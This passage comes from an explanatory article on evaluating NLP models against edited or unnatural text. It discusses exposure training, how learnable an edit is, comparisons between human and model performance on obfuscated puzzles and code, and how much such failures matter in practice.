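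This training raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The performance of ordinarily trained models had also depended heavily on how the words were removed. For BERT on film-review sentences, replacing a word's internal representation with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using a mask token. After the new training, nearly all such differences disappeared. This is strong evidence that they came from unfamiliar input, since the same words were missing in every version.

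Familiarity may not account for all of the 22.9 points. A model trained on fragments also learns to guess from them, a skill that ordinary training does not require.

One removal method filled the gaps with plausible words from a language model and averaged the classifier's predictions over the resulting texts. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although its texts were presumably the most fluent. A plausible wrong word may do more harm than a visible gap because it gives the classifier false evidence.

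Hase and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to every exposure test. A model trained on the edited text is a different model. Even if it does better, the original still failed because somebody changed the words. The retrained model's results show what this kind of model can learn, which is useful to a developer choosing training data but doesn't reassure someone already using the original.

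They distrust failures on unfamiliar input for a different reason. Suppose a classifier learns sentiment from single words and an evaluator then shows it only a mask token. It has to give an answer, but nothing in its training data determined which one, so the answer depends on accidents such as its random initial weights. This suggests a check for anyone who can train several copies of a model from different random starts. If the accuracy drop varies widely between copies that do equally well on the original text, the drop is little evidence of what training taught them.

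### Edits that a model easily notices

If unfamiliarity causes failures, the edits that stand out most to a model should do the most harm. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, tested this with eight edits, four models and three datasets. To measure how easily a model notices an edit, they gave every training text a random label of 0 or 1 and then edited a share of the texts labelled 1. The edit was the only clue to the label. After training,

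learnability = A(edited test texts) − A(the same texts unedited),

where A is accuracy on the random labels. They repeated this with shares from 0.1% to 100% and combined the results into one score.

Separately, they trained the models on the real task and measured how much each edit lowered accuracy. The edits that models learned to notice most easily also lowered accuracy the most, with rank correlations of −0.64 to −0.82 between learnability and the change in accuracy. Adding edited examples to the training data also helped most with these edits (rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85).

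These correlations fit the idea that unfamiliarity causes drops, but the amount of editing could produce them too. The most noticeable edit replaced letters with digits in nearly every word of the sentence, turning "quiet" into "qui3t". An edit that heavy is easy to spot and leaves the model fewer intact words. The two sets of correlations also aren't independent. If training on an edit restores most of the lost accuracy, the edits with the largest drops will automatically show the largest gains. Zhang and colleagues dispute that this explains the gains, but acknowledge they haven't established a causal link between learnability and robustness.

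The scores show that unfamiliarity depends on the model. On film reviews, shuffled words scored 1.74 for XLNet and only 0.59 for TextRNN, a simpler network without pretraining. Doubled punctuation marks reversed the order, scoring 1.09 for XLNet and 2.05 for TextRNN. Pretraining data from the web may contain plenty of repeated punctuation. A human rating of naturalness would be the same for both models, so it can't capture this difference.

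### When people also fail

None of these tests shows whether an edit made the task harder. To find out, evaluators can give people the same items. If the model loses 12 points on edited film reviews and readers lose 7, only about 5 points of the drop are specific to the model. Readers also have to see the originals in a random half of cases, because people make mistakes on ordinary text too. If most readers agree on a new answer, the edit probably changed the right answer. If their answers scatter or they need more time, it probably made the item harder.

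*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) included such a comparison in a benchmark of 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. A typical problem gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver works out the rules. Because many models already know some of the languages, the researchers replaced the letters consistently with other letters. The replacement has to keep every pattern the solution depends on. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u, so those vowels must stay in matching pairs. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and found that the same reasoning still solved the problems.

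The best models' scores fell from about 0.59 to 0.48. In a randomised trial, 172 people each received an original or an altered problem, and performance was 5.70% lower on the altered ones. The new spelling therefore seems to make the problems somewhat harder for anyone. The human drop can't simply be subtracted from the models' drop, because the people worked on six fairly easy problems and the models on all 82, and people might lose more on the hard ones.

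The altered spelling also took more away from the models than from most human solvers, who didn't know the languages to begin with. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got about 7% of the hard-to-guess answers right in the original spelling, apparently by translating directly, and about 1% in the altered spelling. Memorised answers don't fully explain the drop, since it persisted on problems that hadn't been published yet. Much of it may have occurred because the models could no longer use their knowledge of the language.

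People don't always find edited puzzles harder. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) converts similar linguistics puzzles into a matching format and reports no drop in human solvers' performance.

### Students and models on obfuscated code

Two studies from 2026 gave people and models the same edited items. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) showed 50 computer science students short functions and asked what each would return for a given input. A program had obfuscated some of the functions, making them harder to read without changing what they do. It replaced names with meaningless or misleading ones, rearranged the order of execution into a confusing structure, or combined this rearrangement with meaningless names. Each student answered 12 questions and never saw two versions of the same function.

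*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) then ran seven small open models on the same tasks. The table shows results for the students and the two strongest models, which were both trained to reason before answering.

| Version of the code | Students (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B (%) | SmolLM3-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Meaningless names | 38.7 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
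| Misleading names | 38.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Rearranged | 34.1 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Meaningless names and rearranged | 31.1 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

The code with both changes had apparently become harder for everyone, since the students lost 9.4 points on it and the models lost 7.6 and 12.0. An evaluator who saw only the models' results might have attributed their losses to a missing invariance. Misleading names are a better candidate for a weakness of the models, because they lowered the models' scores by 12.0 and 10.8 points and the students' by only 2.4.

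Even that contrast is uncertain, because the students gave only about 120 answers per version. If those answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of misleading names on their scores runs from a gain of about 10 points to a loss of about 14, which includes the models' losses. The interval for the code with both changes also includes zero.

The effect also differed greatly between programming languages, which the averages don't show. In JavaScript, the students' accuracy fell from 43.3% on the original code to 15.9% with both changes. In Python, it rose from 37.5% to 48.2%, though that rise could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names in the Python code led students to guess carelessly.

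Accuracy also understates how much harder the code became. Students spent about 140 seconds on an original function and roughly a minute more on an obfuscated one. Under a strict time limit, people might have lost much more accuracy.

Le and colleagues also found that tasks that were hard for students tended to be hard for the four reasoning models, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. For the other three models, the correlations were 0.02 to 0.10. Each version of a function had only about six student answers, so chance must have weakened all of these correlations. But Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation and never got more than 6% right on any version, so a high correlation doesn't mean that a model understands the code.

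### Does it matter that nobody writes like this?

Researchers disagree about whether failures on unnatural text matter. On one view, they are weak evidence of how a model will perform in real use. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so such edits would rarely succeed against a real system. It accepts them only for making models more robust. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) likewise requires that people can't easily notice an attack. Many attacks fail by that standard, since readers surveyed by Dyrmishi and colleagues recognised 60% of the altered texts.

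The opposing view is that people cope with a great deal of odd text, so a model that understands language should too. Real messages contain typing errors, slang and clumsy translations, and hostile users have no need to write naturally. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022), Chen and colleagues question whether adversarial changes must be imperceptible. Someone sending an abusive message needs the filter to miss it and the victim to understand it. The victim may notice the strange spelling of "1d1ot" and still understand the insult.

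Grammar checkers are also a weaker defence than the survey suggests. Chiang and Lee found that they miss many bad edits, and a system that rejected every message with a mistake would turn away many honest users.

Much of the disagreement goes away once each side says what it is claiming about the model. For a claim about ordinary use, what matters is how often people write such text. If a share wₖ of real inputs contains edit k, and that edit lowers accuracy by Δₖ points, the loss in use is roughly

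Σ wₖΔₖ.

Suppose accuracy drops 12 points on reviews containing thesaurus words like "brawny", which make up 0.5% of reviews, and 3 points on reviews containing typing errors, which make up 20%. The thesaurus words then lower overall accuracy by 0.06 points and the typing errors by 0.6. The sceptics are largely right to discount failures on such rare words, and the very small losses from real edits to Wikipedia passages support them. But their argument works only if the text is rare, and the evaluator needs usage data to know that.

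For a claim about worst-case reliability, it hardly matters how often such text occurs, because an attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. It also doesn't matter whether a filter failed because it lacked an invariance or because the spelling was strange. The edited text only has to keep whatever the attacker needs, such as an insult the victim can read or code that still runs. An edit that readers can't understand doesn't meet this requirement, even if the model gets it wrong.

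A claim about an ability, such as understanding synonyms or following an argument, needs the most evidence. A failure on odd text counts against the model only if having the ability would normally be enough to succeed. Human results are useful because people who have the ability and still fail show that the item also demands something else. Exposure tests help show whether unfamiliarity contributed to the failure. If exposure to 100 examples of "and true is true" removes a performance drop, an evaluator shouldn't conclude that the model couldn't do inference, but can still say that it was easy to distract.

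Success on unnatural text needs the same scrutiny. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025) garbled programming and mathematics problems until people couldn't read them and key instructions were missing. Every model tested could still solve some of them. The effect disappeared on problems published after the models' training data ended, so the models had probably recognised the older problems from fragments. Accuracy on a well-known benchmark may therefore drop only slightly because the model remembers the questions, and evaluators who want to test an ability should also apply the edits to newly written questions.
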